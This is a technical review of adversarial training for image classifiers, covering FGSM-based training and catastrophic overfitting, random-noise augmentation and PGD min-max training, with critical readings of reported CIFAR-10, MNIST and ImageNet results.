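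A network trained on a one-step attack had 73.9% accuracy against that attack at 16 levels, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network and close to the 77.6% on clean images. Against an attack that took many small steps towards the least likely label, the trained network's accuracy was 1.5% and the ordinary network's was 0.7%. Against another many-step attack, which moved away from the true label, the trained network's accuracy was 23.2% and the ordinary network's was 25.9%. The training therefore gave almost no protection against attacks that searched the same ball more carefully.

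Networks trained on FGSM examples were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, so the pattern it adds depends on that label. Kurakin and colleagues believe that the network learns to recognise this simple pattern, and they named the effect label leaking. They count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an image perturbed using the true label but misclassifies the same image perturbed without it. They also re-examined the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples in 2014. It leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, too few to notice beside the many errors that the attack still caused.

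Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that it persisted, and gives an explanation closer to the ripple. For some small perturbations, the gradients at clean images and their perturbed versions were slightly negatively correlated, so a step along the clean image's gradient could lower the loss. Replacing the true label with the predicted one leaves FGSM unchanged on every image that the network already classifies correctly, which makes the disagreement less surprising.

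### Random steps and borrowed examples

Tramèr and colleagues proposed R+FGSM, which moves the image a little at random before computing the gradient. The random step takes the attack away from the bend around the original image. In the ripple example, the slope has the right sign at about two thirds of starting points, so one random restart would usually expose the error.

R+FGSM was an unreliable training method. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, retested it on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and ten random seeds. Accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the outcome depended mainly on the seed. The method first moves each pixel value up or down by ε/2 at random, then by another ε/2 according to the gradient, so each value ends up either unchanged or changed by exactly ε. When Wong and colleagues drew the starting point uniformly from the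 whole ε-ball and took a full step of ε, average accuracy rose to 86.2% with a standard deviation below one point.

Tramèr and colleagues also proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds examples computed against other, already trained networks. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) explains that this separates generating the examples from training the new network. Changes to the new network's loss surface cannot weaken an attack computed on an old network, and perturbations that fool one network often fool another. However, the examples still cover only a few directions around each image.

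### How many directions fail at once

Simple geometry gives an idea of how many directions a single-direction method may leave open. Take a linear classifier with ℓ2 margin $D$ and consider perturbations of length $r$. A perturbation in direction $u$ reaches the boundary only if the component of $u$ along the boundary's normal is at least $D/r$. If $k$ mutually perpendicular directions all succeed, the squares of their components along the normal add up to at least $kD^2/r^2$. By Pythagoras's theorem that sum cannot exceed 1, so

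$$k\;\le\;(r/D)^2 .$$

The attacker can reach this limit, rounded down, by choosing directions that all make the same angle with the normal. In 3,072 dimensions, an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. With a margin of 0.5, up to 12 perpendicular perturbations of that length can each fool the classifier. Combinations of those 12 directions also fool it if they point far enough towards the boundary.

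The linear classifier makes all 12 errors because its decision boundary, a plane, is too close to the image. Training that moves the plane beyond the reach of the worst perturbation corrects them all. But a network with a curved boundary can become correct at the FGSM point and stay wrong along the other directions.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020, Wong and colleagues revisited FGSM training, which researchers had long dismissed as ineffective. Their version starts each attack at a uniformly random point in the ball, takes one step of size 1.25ε and clips the result back to the ball. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, 12 minutes of this training gave 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Training on seven-step PGD examples, with the same engineering improvements, gave 50.7% but took 69 minutes.

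On a small MNIST network, robustness could be proved with an exact solver as well as tested with attacks. The solver proved 96.8% of test images robust at ε = 0.1 after random-start FGSM training, and 96.7% after PGD training. Training on one-step examples can therefore produce robustness in every direction. The solver could not finish at the training radius of ε = 0.3, so the proofs cover only a third of that radius. They also cover no dataset larger than MNIST.

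Small changes to the training method made it fail. Starting the attack at the image itself gave 85.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under PGD. Using a random start with a step of 16/255 gave almost the same result. In each case the network became fairly robust early in training, then lost all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training images). Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

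*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measured the collapse during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so an engineer who checked only FGSM accuracy would have thought the model had become more robust. Wong and colleagues recommended running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping at the first sharp drop in accuracy. In the plain FGSM run, this kept accuracy under PGD at 38.9% but left clean accuracy at 71.1%, because training had ended early.

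### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues attributed their success to the greater variety of perturbations from random starts, which fall throughout the ball, whereas those from plain FGSM fall only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving ten-step PGD perturbations to the corners before training on them. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% after training on ordinary PGD perturbations, so a lack of variety cannot explain why FGSM training fails.

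They proposed that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. If η is uniform between −ε and ε, a step of size α follows, and clipping returns the result to the ball, the average squared ℓ2 length is

$$d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\right).$$

At α = 1.25ε, this corresponds to a typical change of about 0.89ε per pixel value, or 7/255 when ε is 8/255. Curvature affects a shorter perturbation less, because the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the length. If this is why the random start helps, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should do as well, and it did. With early stopping, its accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step. The random start extended the range in which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255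 accuracy under PGD was again zero.

To measure curvature, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The cosine of the angle between the two, which they call gradient alignment, is 1 for a linear loss surface and near 0 when the gradients are unrelated. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

They then reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. A small random change to the image switched many of this filter's outputs on or off, which changed the gradient completely. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

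Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb E_{\eta}\big[\,1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big].$$

The penalty rises when gradients in the ball point in different directions, so it discourages bends of the kind that mislead FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained and tested each method at the same radius, without early stopping:

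| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 33.2% |

Two-step PGD training also collapsed in some runs at 16/255, so a second step postpones the problem without removing it. GradAlign prevented the collapse, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. The figures under PGD come from 1,000 test images, and λ was chosen using test data, so small differences between methods deserve little weight. The ImageNet results did not fit the pattern well. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and at 6/255 the random-start version collapsed but the plain version did not.

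### Noise before the step

Other researchers made the perturbation longer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that length causes the collapse. In *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) add uniform noise of up to ε to each pixel value, take a full FGSM step from the noisy image, and do not clip the result back to the ε-ball, so a pixel value can change by up to 2ε. If the signs of the noise and the step are unrelated, the typical change is about 1.15ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues proposed a similar method, N-FGSM, in 2022. According to *SORA* (2026), it uses stronger noise and also leaves out the clipping.

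*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) offers a possible solution to the puzzle. It reached the same idea by simplifying GradAlign until only the noise on the image remained, which was still enough to prevent the collapse. The paper attributes this to a less curved loss surface around each image, and its tests counted against the alternative explanation that noisy copies help simply as extra training data. If the paper's explanation is right, the length of the perturbation matters only because curvature matters, and noise can reduce curvature directly.

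Schwinn and colleagues also warned that random-start FGSM training often hides the gradient, so networks withstand PGD but not gradient-free attacks. Accuracy under PGD alone may therefore overstate the robustness these methods provide. Later comparisons usually rely on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which works without gradients. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) cites results from a benchmark of fast methods, in which accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 43.1% for the random start, 47.8% for N-FGSM and 48.0% for GradAlign. Plain FGSM still scored 37.3% because the benchmark keeps the best checkpoint, which usually comes from before the collapse.

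### Explanations and remedies in 2025 and 2026

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that a few "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse. On these examples, the one-step attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, as in the ripple example. Penalizing them prevented the collapse in the thesis's own experiments. In the benchmark, a version of the method with added noise did well on CIFAR-10, at 47.4%, but averaged 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, which suggests that some runs still collapsed.

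*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network return a chosen label. On this view, the network overfits to the FGSM pattern as if it were a backdoor trigger. This account resembles the older explanation of label leaking.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated on a few pixel values. FGSM discards this information because it uses only the sign of each gradient value. The paper proposes replacing the sign step with one based on another norm. Training with this step, noise, and a penalty on changes in the network's output gave 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The same recipe with the ordinary FGSM step collapsed on one of three seeds, so the new step seems to have helped,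 although three seeds are few.

Pan saved the network's weights every 100 batches during the collapse. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. When Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level and was no lower at the end, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so nothing corrects the drift.

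This finding complicates the idea that networks bend the loss surface because doing so lowers the training loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a sharp rise in FGSM accuracy, which suggests a real gain on the training attack. Pan's softened labels may hide part of that gain, because they keep the loss well above zero even for correct answers. However, the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so the weight update doesn't account for how the perturbation would change with the weights. Training therefore doesn't directly reward a weaker attack, though it also does nothing to restore a strong one.

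Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best value. It is used with a training method that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset averaged 50.5%. Multi-step PGD training also reached 50.5% with averaged weights, compared with 44.3% without averaging, so averaging explains much of the progress since 2020.

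Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses its robustness too. In one run of the underlying method, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the trigger would have missed the collapse. Some remedies work at the usual radius on CIFAR-10, but nobody can yet predict which run will collapse.

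### A transformation computed beforehand

All these methods compute the attack against the network being trained. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead use the Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA), a second network that turns an image into a perturbation in one pass. They train the augmenter for ten epochs to raise the loss of a classifier whose weights they randomly reinitialize at the start of each epoch. They then freeze the augmenter and use it to perturb the final classifier's training images, with ε = 0.03.

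A frozen augmenter rules out the degenerate minimum, because the classifier cannot weaken an attack that does not depend on its gradient. But the augmenter always gives the same image the same perturbation, so the classifier can fit that one direction and remain wrong in others. Any robustness in those other directions has to come from generalisation.

Wang and colleagues claim the best robustness among defences based on data augmentation. On CIFAR-10 they report 92.3% clean accuracy, 54.6% under FGSM and 48.8% under PGD. These figures are for a combination of UAA, softened labels and two other augmentations, RandomErasing and AugMix. Under PGD, UAA without RandomErasing and AugMix reached 25.1%, and those two without UAA reached 33.6%. UAA appears to contribute to the combined result but falls well short of it alone.

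The tests covered FGSM with and without a random start, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack, and an attack that changes individual pixels, but not AutoAttack. Only the pixel attack needed no gradient, but it changes a few values by large amounts, so it does not search the small ℓ∞ ball that the claim covers.

Some results also suggest that the PGD attack was too weak. Ten well-chosen PGD steps should normally lower accuracy at least as much as one FGSM step in the same ball, yet on CIFAR-100 the combined method scored 30.5% under PGD and only 19.5% under FGSM. The PGD-trained network used for comparison on CIFAR-10 scored 68.0% under PGD and 49.0% under FGSM. Until someone repeats the test with stronger attacks, 48.8% is only a loose upper bound on the method's robust accuracy.

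## Experiments with training on noise drawn from a sphere

Like the frozen augmenter of Wang and colleagues, random noise does not depend on the gradient of the network in training, so the network cannot learn to weaken it. Noise also takes almost no computation, and an engineer can draw a new direction for every image at every step. Its weakness is that nearly every random direction runs almost parallel to the decision boundary. The theorems on noisy copies limit what such training guarantees for the worst classifier that fits the copies, so it takes experiments to show how robust an actual network becomes.

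### How to draw the noise

To pick a direction with no preference for any other, an engineer draws $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, treats them as a vector $z$ and divides by its length. This works because the probability density of $z$ depends only on its length, so all directions are equally likely. Multiplying by $r$ gives a point on the sphere of radius $r$. For a point in the full ball, the engineer also draws a number $U$ evenly between 0 and 1 and scales by its $d$-th root:

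$$\delta_{\text{sphere}}=r\,\frac{z}{\|z\|_2},\qquad \delta_{\text{ball}}=r\,U^{1/d}\,\frac{z}{\|z\|_2}.$$

The root is needed because the share of the ball's volume within a distance $s$ of the centre is $(s/r)^d$. Scaling by $U$ itself would put half of the points within $r/2$ of the centre, where a ball in 3,072 dimensions has almost no volume. With the root, a point lands within $0.9985\,r$ of the centre with probability $0.9985^{3072}$, or about 1%. The other 99% of points lie in the outer 0.15% of the radius, so drawing noise from the ball is almost the same as drawing it from the surface.

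Other common kinds of noise also lie close to a sphere. The length of Gaussian noise is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ and varies by only about 1.3% for small colour photographs. If each value changes by a uniformly random amount between $-a$ and $a$, the noise comes from a cube, but its length is about $a\sqrt{d/3}$ and varies by less than 1%. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, point out that noise from a cube or a Gaussian therefore behaves very much like noise from a ball. This makes experiments with any of the three relevant to training on spherical noise.

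### Bamboo

Yang and colleagues published Bamboo, a "ball-shape data augmentation", in the *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*. They objected to defences built against known attacks, and also said that the leading defences required too much computation. They present Bamboo as the first augmentation method designed for general robustness without assuming anything about the attack.

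In their abstract, Yang and colleagues claim that Bamboo substantially improves robustness "against arbitrary types of attacks and noises". They also claim better results than earlier adversarial training, robust optimization and other augmentation methods with the same number of data points. The abstract does not report accuracies, the radius or the number of copies, and it does not name the attacks, so readers cannot judge the size of the gain from it.

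The word "arbitrary" is stronger than any experiment could justify, since an experiment can only run particular attacks. The method also still relies on an assumption, because choosing the radius of the ball means guessing how far an attacker will move the image. The abstract does not specify which version of adversarial training Bamboo beat in the comparison at equal numbers of data points. This matters because adversarial training is much stronger when it recomputes its examples as the network changes than when it adds a fixed set once.

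### Better in noise, a little better under attack

Ford and colleagues measured how noise training affects robustness to random and worst-case perturbations, to test whether the two improve together. Others had already proposed noise training as a defence. For every image in every batch, Ford and colleagues drew σ uniformly between zero and a maximum, then added Gaussian noise with that σ. The lengths of the noise vectors therefore varied, reaching about 22 on CIFAR-10 when the maximum σ was 0.4. Ford and colleagues compared the resulting networks with an ordinary network and with the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples.

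For random and natural changes, they used a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Average over corruptions | Shot noise | JPEG compression | Contrast, most severe | Fog, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 77.2% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
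| PGD examples | 80.9% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 19.4% | 38.0% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 82.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |

Training on noise worked extremely well against shot noise, a kind of random noise that the network had not been trained on. But it made the network much worse at handling reduced contrast, which occurs in ordinary photography. Although the training noise was drawn equally from all directions, it almost never pointed in the direction of a contrast reduction, which moves all the pixel values towards one another. Training on PGD examples also made the network worse at handling reduced contrast, but to a lesser degree.

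The gains could also depend on details a person would hardly notice, such as JPEG compression. On ImageNet, noise training raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% when Ford and colleagues corrupted the images in memory, but only from 38.8% to 42.7% on the benchmark's published files, which are JPEG-compressed. In the most severe Gaussian noise, one noise-trained network had 57% accuracy on the uncompressed images and 10% on the compressed ones.

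Tests using PGD with 100 steps showed that noise training "moderately improves" robustness to worst-case perturbations, and that training on PGD examples improves it more. Both methods increased the amount of noise the network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error that PGD found. Noise training increased noise tolerance more, while PGD training increased the distance more.

A stronger attack would probably shorten these distances without changing their order. The half-space relation predicts the distances without using gradients, so it can serve as a check on PGD. For the noise-trained networks, the distances PGD found roughly matched the prediction. If noise training had only hidden the gradient, PGD should have missed the nearby errors and found distances much larger than predicted.

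On MNIST, the PGD-trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues was robust to small adversarial perturbations but had only 78.2% accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Researchers had already noticed that such a network can learn to threshold the pixel values, turning every grey level into black or white. Thresholding removes small changes to digits on a plain background, but noise with σ = 0.3 often pushes a value across the threshold.

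### Fitting the noise without learning it

Ford and colleagues found that training on many noisy copies of images did not make a network reliable even in the noise it was trained on. With σ = 0.15 on CIFAR-10, a network classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. With σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. These networks were trained with fresh noise in every batch, so a shortage of noisy copies cannot fully explain why their accuracy in noise did not carry over to new images.

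The remaining errors matter because in high dimensions even a low error rate in noise implies errors nearby. Ford and colleagues estimated the error rate of a network trained on noise with σ = 0.1, using copies of each test image with the same noise added. For about 40% of the images, the network misclassified at least one in 1,000 noisy copies. If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error is within 0.31 of such an image, which is inside the commonly used ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A margin of 0.5 would require an error rate below about three in ten million.

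*A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) tested an Inception-ResNet network trained with Gaussian noise on CHEST, a medical-imaging dataset. The network had 75% accuracy on clean images, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. Both networks scored zero after five steps of the basic iterative method, an early relative of PGD that also takes repeated small gradient steps, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. The paper's own defence scored 65% and 63% under the same two attacks, but five steps are few, so those figures are only upper bounds on its robustness.

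### Ten copies that never change

Chernyak, Raj and colleagues (2021) report the most favourable results for noise training in *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*. They assumed that the label stays the same within an ℓ∞ ball around each training image. Before training, they drew ten points from each ball, added them to the training set and kept them fixed. On CIFAR-10, they changed each pixel value by a uniformly random amount of up to 16/255, twice the radius of the later attacks, which gives noise with an ℓ2 length of about 2.0.

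They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, each with its own set of noisy copies, and attacked them at 8/255. The first four rows of this table show single networks that they trained for comparison, and the last row shows the average of the five:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.8% | 46.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Fresh uniform noise | 95.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
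| Fresh Gaussian noise | 96.1% | 58.4% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Clean images and fresh Gaussian noise | 95.0% | 62.0% | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| Clean images and ten fixed copies | 91.6% | 64.1% | 46.4% | 40.8% |

The methods differ far more under PGD than under FGSM, and the network with fixed copies is much more robust to PGD than the others. Under FGSM alone, even the undefended network appears fairly robust, and every kind of noise appears to help a little.

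Chernyak and colleagues suggest that fresh noise makes the training loss vary too much, because the network almost never trains on the same example twice. But their comparison does not isolate that cause, because with ten fixed copies the network also trains on many more noisy images in each pass through the data than with one fresh copy. With only one fixed copy per image, accuracy under 100-step PGD fell to 7.8%, not far above the 4.2% for fresh uniform noise and below the 20.3% for clean images with fresh Gaussian noise. The number of copies may therefore explain more of the gain than keeping them fixed does.

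They also compared their method with the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 45.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD. The best of their five networks reached 51.9%, but the average was 40.8%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Their claim to have beaten PGD training on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on choosing the best network after the attack. The advantage in clean accuracy is clearer, with an average of 91.6% compared with 87.3%. The method does not save much computation, since they estimate that each added copy takes as much computation as one step of PGD during training.

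On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, the figures were higher still. Accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 20.9% with one copy to 57.1% with five, 67.8% with ten and 80.2% with twenty, compared with 47.5% for the PGD-trained network. But widening the noise range to 32/255 lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### Is the gain real?

These gains are hard to reconcile with the geometry. Noise of length 2.0 in 3,072 dimensions typically moves an image by 0.036 along any one direction. Ten noisy copies of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make 500,000 copies, and the one that moves furthest along a given direction moves only about 0.17. This agrees with the limit that Rajput and colleagues proved for the guaranteed margin. An attacker with a radius of 8/255 can move an image by up to 1.74 in one well-chosen direction, about ten times as far as the furthest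 copy. Any robustness at that distance has to come from how the network generalises, because the training set contains almost no information about changes that large in a single direction.

The MNIST results suggest that the attacks are failing, although the network may really generalise this well. With ten copies and uniform noise of up to 0.3, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 99.49%, the same as on clean images. FGSM lowered accuracy to 98.89%, and PGD examples computed against other networks trained in the same way lowered it to 98.40%. An attack with full access to the network's gradient should lower accuracy at least as much as one computed against another network, and a hundred steps should lower it at least as much as FGSM's single step. The opposite happened in both cases, and the usual cause of this is gradient masking.

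Networks trained on Gaussian noise show a similar reversal on MNIST, with higher accuracy under PGD (95.9%) than under FGSM (90.0%). Either kind of network could still have high true robust accuracy, but the PGD results are little evidence of it.

On CIFAR-10, the attacks rank as expected, with PGD lowering accuracy more than transferred examples do. But accuracy kept falling as PGD took more steps, from 52.2% after 7 steps to 46.4% after 20 and 40.8% after 100, so the attack had not found the worst case. On SVHN, accuracy stopped falling at 20 steps, which Chernyak and colleagues took as a sign that the attack had converged. The plateau is also consistent with a vanishing gradient, which would stop the attack from making progress.

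Accuracy also depended heavily on which network the adversarial examples were transferred from. On CIFAR-10, it was 88.2% against PGD examples computed on an ordinary network, 73.9% against those from a PGD-trained network and 65.2% against those from other networks with fixed noisy copies. Testing only with examples from an ordinary network would therefore have overstated the defence's robustness. Chernyak and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, and such a test could well lower their figures further.

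Ford and colleagues suggested measuring accuracy in random noise as a simple check for hidden gradients. They tested several published defences that were already known to make gradient attacks fail by hiding gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check is of little use here, because a network trained on noise should do better in noise whether or not its resistance to attacks is real.

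Chernyak and colleagues added random noise to test images and recorded how much the loss changed. The average change was 0.036 for their network and 0.6 for the ordinary one. They conclude that their network's loss is flatter around each test image. The measurements support this well for random directions, but they don't show how steep the loss is in the few directions an attacker would choose.

### Noise runs out of errors

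Experiments by Sutton and colleagues show how thoroughly random noise can miss those few directions. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class tasks, such as aeroplanes versus cats, and trained a small convolutional network on each. They then attacked every image using the gradient and recorded the length ε of the smallest perturbation in the attack's direction that changed the label. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls around the image with radii of up to 10ε.

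The typical network had 95.8% accuracy on test images, and the attack succeeded on 90.0% of them. When the random perturbations were twice as long as the attack's, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error on 0.17% of the susceptible images. At five times the length the share was 2.6%, and at ten times it was 40.6%. For two large networks trained on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values, the shares at ten times the length were only 2.5% and 1.4%.

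Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for a flat boundary at distance ε. A random perturbation from a ball of radius ρ causes an error with probability at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\rho^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

With ρ = 10ε and 3,072 dimensions, this comes to about one in ten million. At that rate, 2,000 draws per image should find an error for about one image in 5,000, but on CIFAR-10 they found one for about two in five. The networks were much more sensitive to random noise than the bound allows for a margin of ε. The boundaries may bend towards the images, or the true margins may have been shorter than ε, since the attack searched in only one direction. If the boundary is flat, an attack that overestimated the distance to the nearest error by about 60% would explain the figure.

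The bound also suggests why noise training stalls. Sutton and colleagues considered two classes spread evenly over the two halves of a high-dimensional ball. If the halves touch, most images lie within about $1/\sqrt d$ of the boundary. Random noise of fixed length moves an image by a similar amount perpendicular to the boundary, so it often causes errors, whatever the dimension. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the chance of an error falls exponentially as the dimension grows. Random noise therefore rarely reveals the remaining vulnerability once there is even a small margin.

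The same thing should happen in training. With noise of length 2.0, about one noisy copy in 740 is misclassified when the margin is 0.11, but only one in 3.5 million when the margin is 0.18. Beyond that point, the noisy copies reveal almost no errors for training to correct. The loss can still push the boundary outwards a little, because it rewards confident answers as well as correct ones. Longer noise would postpone this, but it would also obscure the image.

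Sutton and colleagues concluded from tests on CIFAR-10 that training with even large random perturbations did not significantly reduce susceptibility to attack and greatly lowered accuracy. A stronger attack would be unlikely to change this conclusion, since it would only find more errors. Ford and colleagues reported better results, with a moderate gain in robustness to attacks and, on ImageNet with σ up to 0.4, a drop in clean accuracy from 75.9% to only 74.2%.

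The results may disagree partly because the two groups used different measures. Sutton and colleagues counted the images on which an attack succeeded, so an image whose margin had doubled still counted as susceptible if the attack could reach the new boundary. Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error, so they could detect a small improvement.

Sutton and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions before adding noise. Going from 3,072 dimensions to 30 would lower the $\sqrt d$ factor between random noise and the worst perturbation from 55 to about 5.5. But the classifier would have much less detail to work with, and an attacker could still choose the worst direction within the remaining 30 dimensions.

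### Adding a worst case to the augmentation

Doubts about augmentation as a defence also apply to methods other than adding plain noise. *Rethinking Data Augmentation* re-examines methods proposed to improve adversarial robustness and reports contradictory evidence. It tests five kinds of augmentation, increasing the probability that each image is altered.

*DRO-Augment Framework* (2025) gives augmentation a more limited role, presenting methods such as AugMix and NoisyMix, which train on varied mixtures and distortions of images, as a way to improve robustness to natural corruptions and unseen perturbations. It then combines augmentation with Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the average loss on the worst data distribution within a set distance ρ of a reference distribution. Noise training averages the loss over perturbations drawn in advance, but this robust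 loss depends on which changes harm the current network most. Finding those changes during training requires the extra computation that random noise was meant to avoid.

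## Experiments with training on the worst direction found by search

PGD adversarial training does this extra computation at every step. It searches for the worst perturbation of each training image against the current network, then trains the network on the result. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

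The attacker tries to find the perturbation in the ball with the highest loss (the maximum inside the brackets), and the trainer tries to choose weights that keep this highest loss small on average over the images (the minimum outside).

Solving the inner problem exactly would cover every direction at once, because no other point in the ball has a higher loss than the solution. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the maximum loss over the ball is below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), the correct label has a probability above one half at every point, so the network classifies them all correctly.

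### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255. Each training step starts by moving every pixel value in the batch by a random amount of up to eight brightness levels. Seven gradient steps follow, each of which moves every value two levels in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any value that has left the ball. Seven steps can cover 14 of the 16 levels across the ball, so a value can reach either side from most starting points. The weights stay fixed during this search.

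The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, as in ordinary training. It can then discard the perturbations, because the next search has to run against the new weights. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the search several times per step, since each image gets a new random start the next time it appears in training.

Repeating the search during training lets one point per image protect the whole ball around that image. If an update corrects an error in one direction but creates an error in another, a later search can find the new error and training can correct it. A seven-step search from a random start is also much harder to mislead than the single step of FGSM.

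### What Danskin's theorem requires

The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation itself depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, says when this is legitimate. Write $\varphi(\theta)$ for the highest loss in the ball around one image. Suppose that the set of perturbations is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in the weights, and that its gradient varies continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

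$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

A small change in the weights may shift the worst perturbation slightly, but to first order the shift does not affect the maximum.

Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly. Common components such as ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues expected these not to matter, because training should almost never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only a local maximum. The theorem then applies only to the part of the ball where that point is the maximum, so the update reduces the worst loss there but not necessarily in the rest of the ball.

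A subtler problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state that a step against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss, but they prove only that a step along that gradient raises it. Suppose a network has one weight θ, and the loss is $1+\theta$ at perturbation A and $1-2\theta$ at perturbation B. At θ = 0, both losses are 1. If the search returns A, training might lower θ to −0.1, which reduces the loss at A to 0.9 but raises the loss at B, and so the worst-case loss, to 1.2. The next search finds B, and training on it raises θ again. In this example θ stays near 0, where the worst-case loss is lowest, but nothing guarantees similar behavior in a deep network.

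### A hundred thousand restarts

To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points in the ball, until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball and in nearly perpendicular directions. Yet the losses at these maxima were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the PGD-trained ones.

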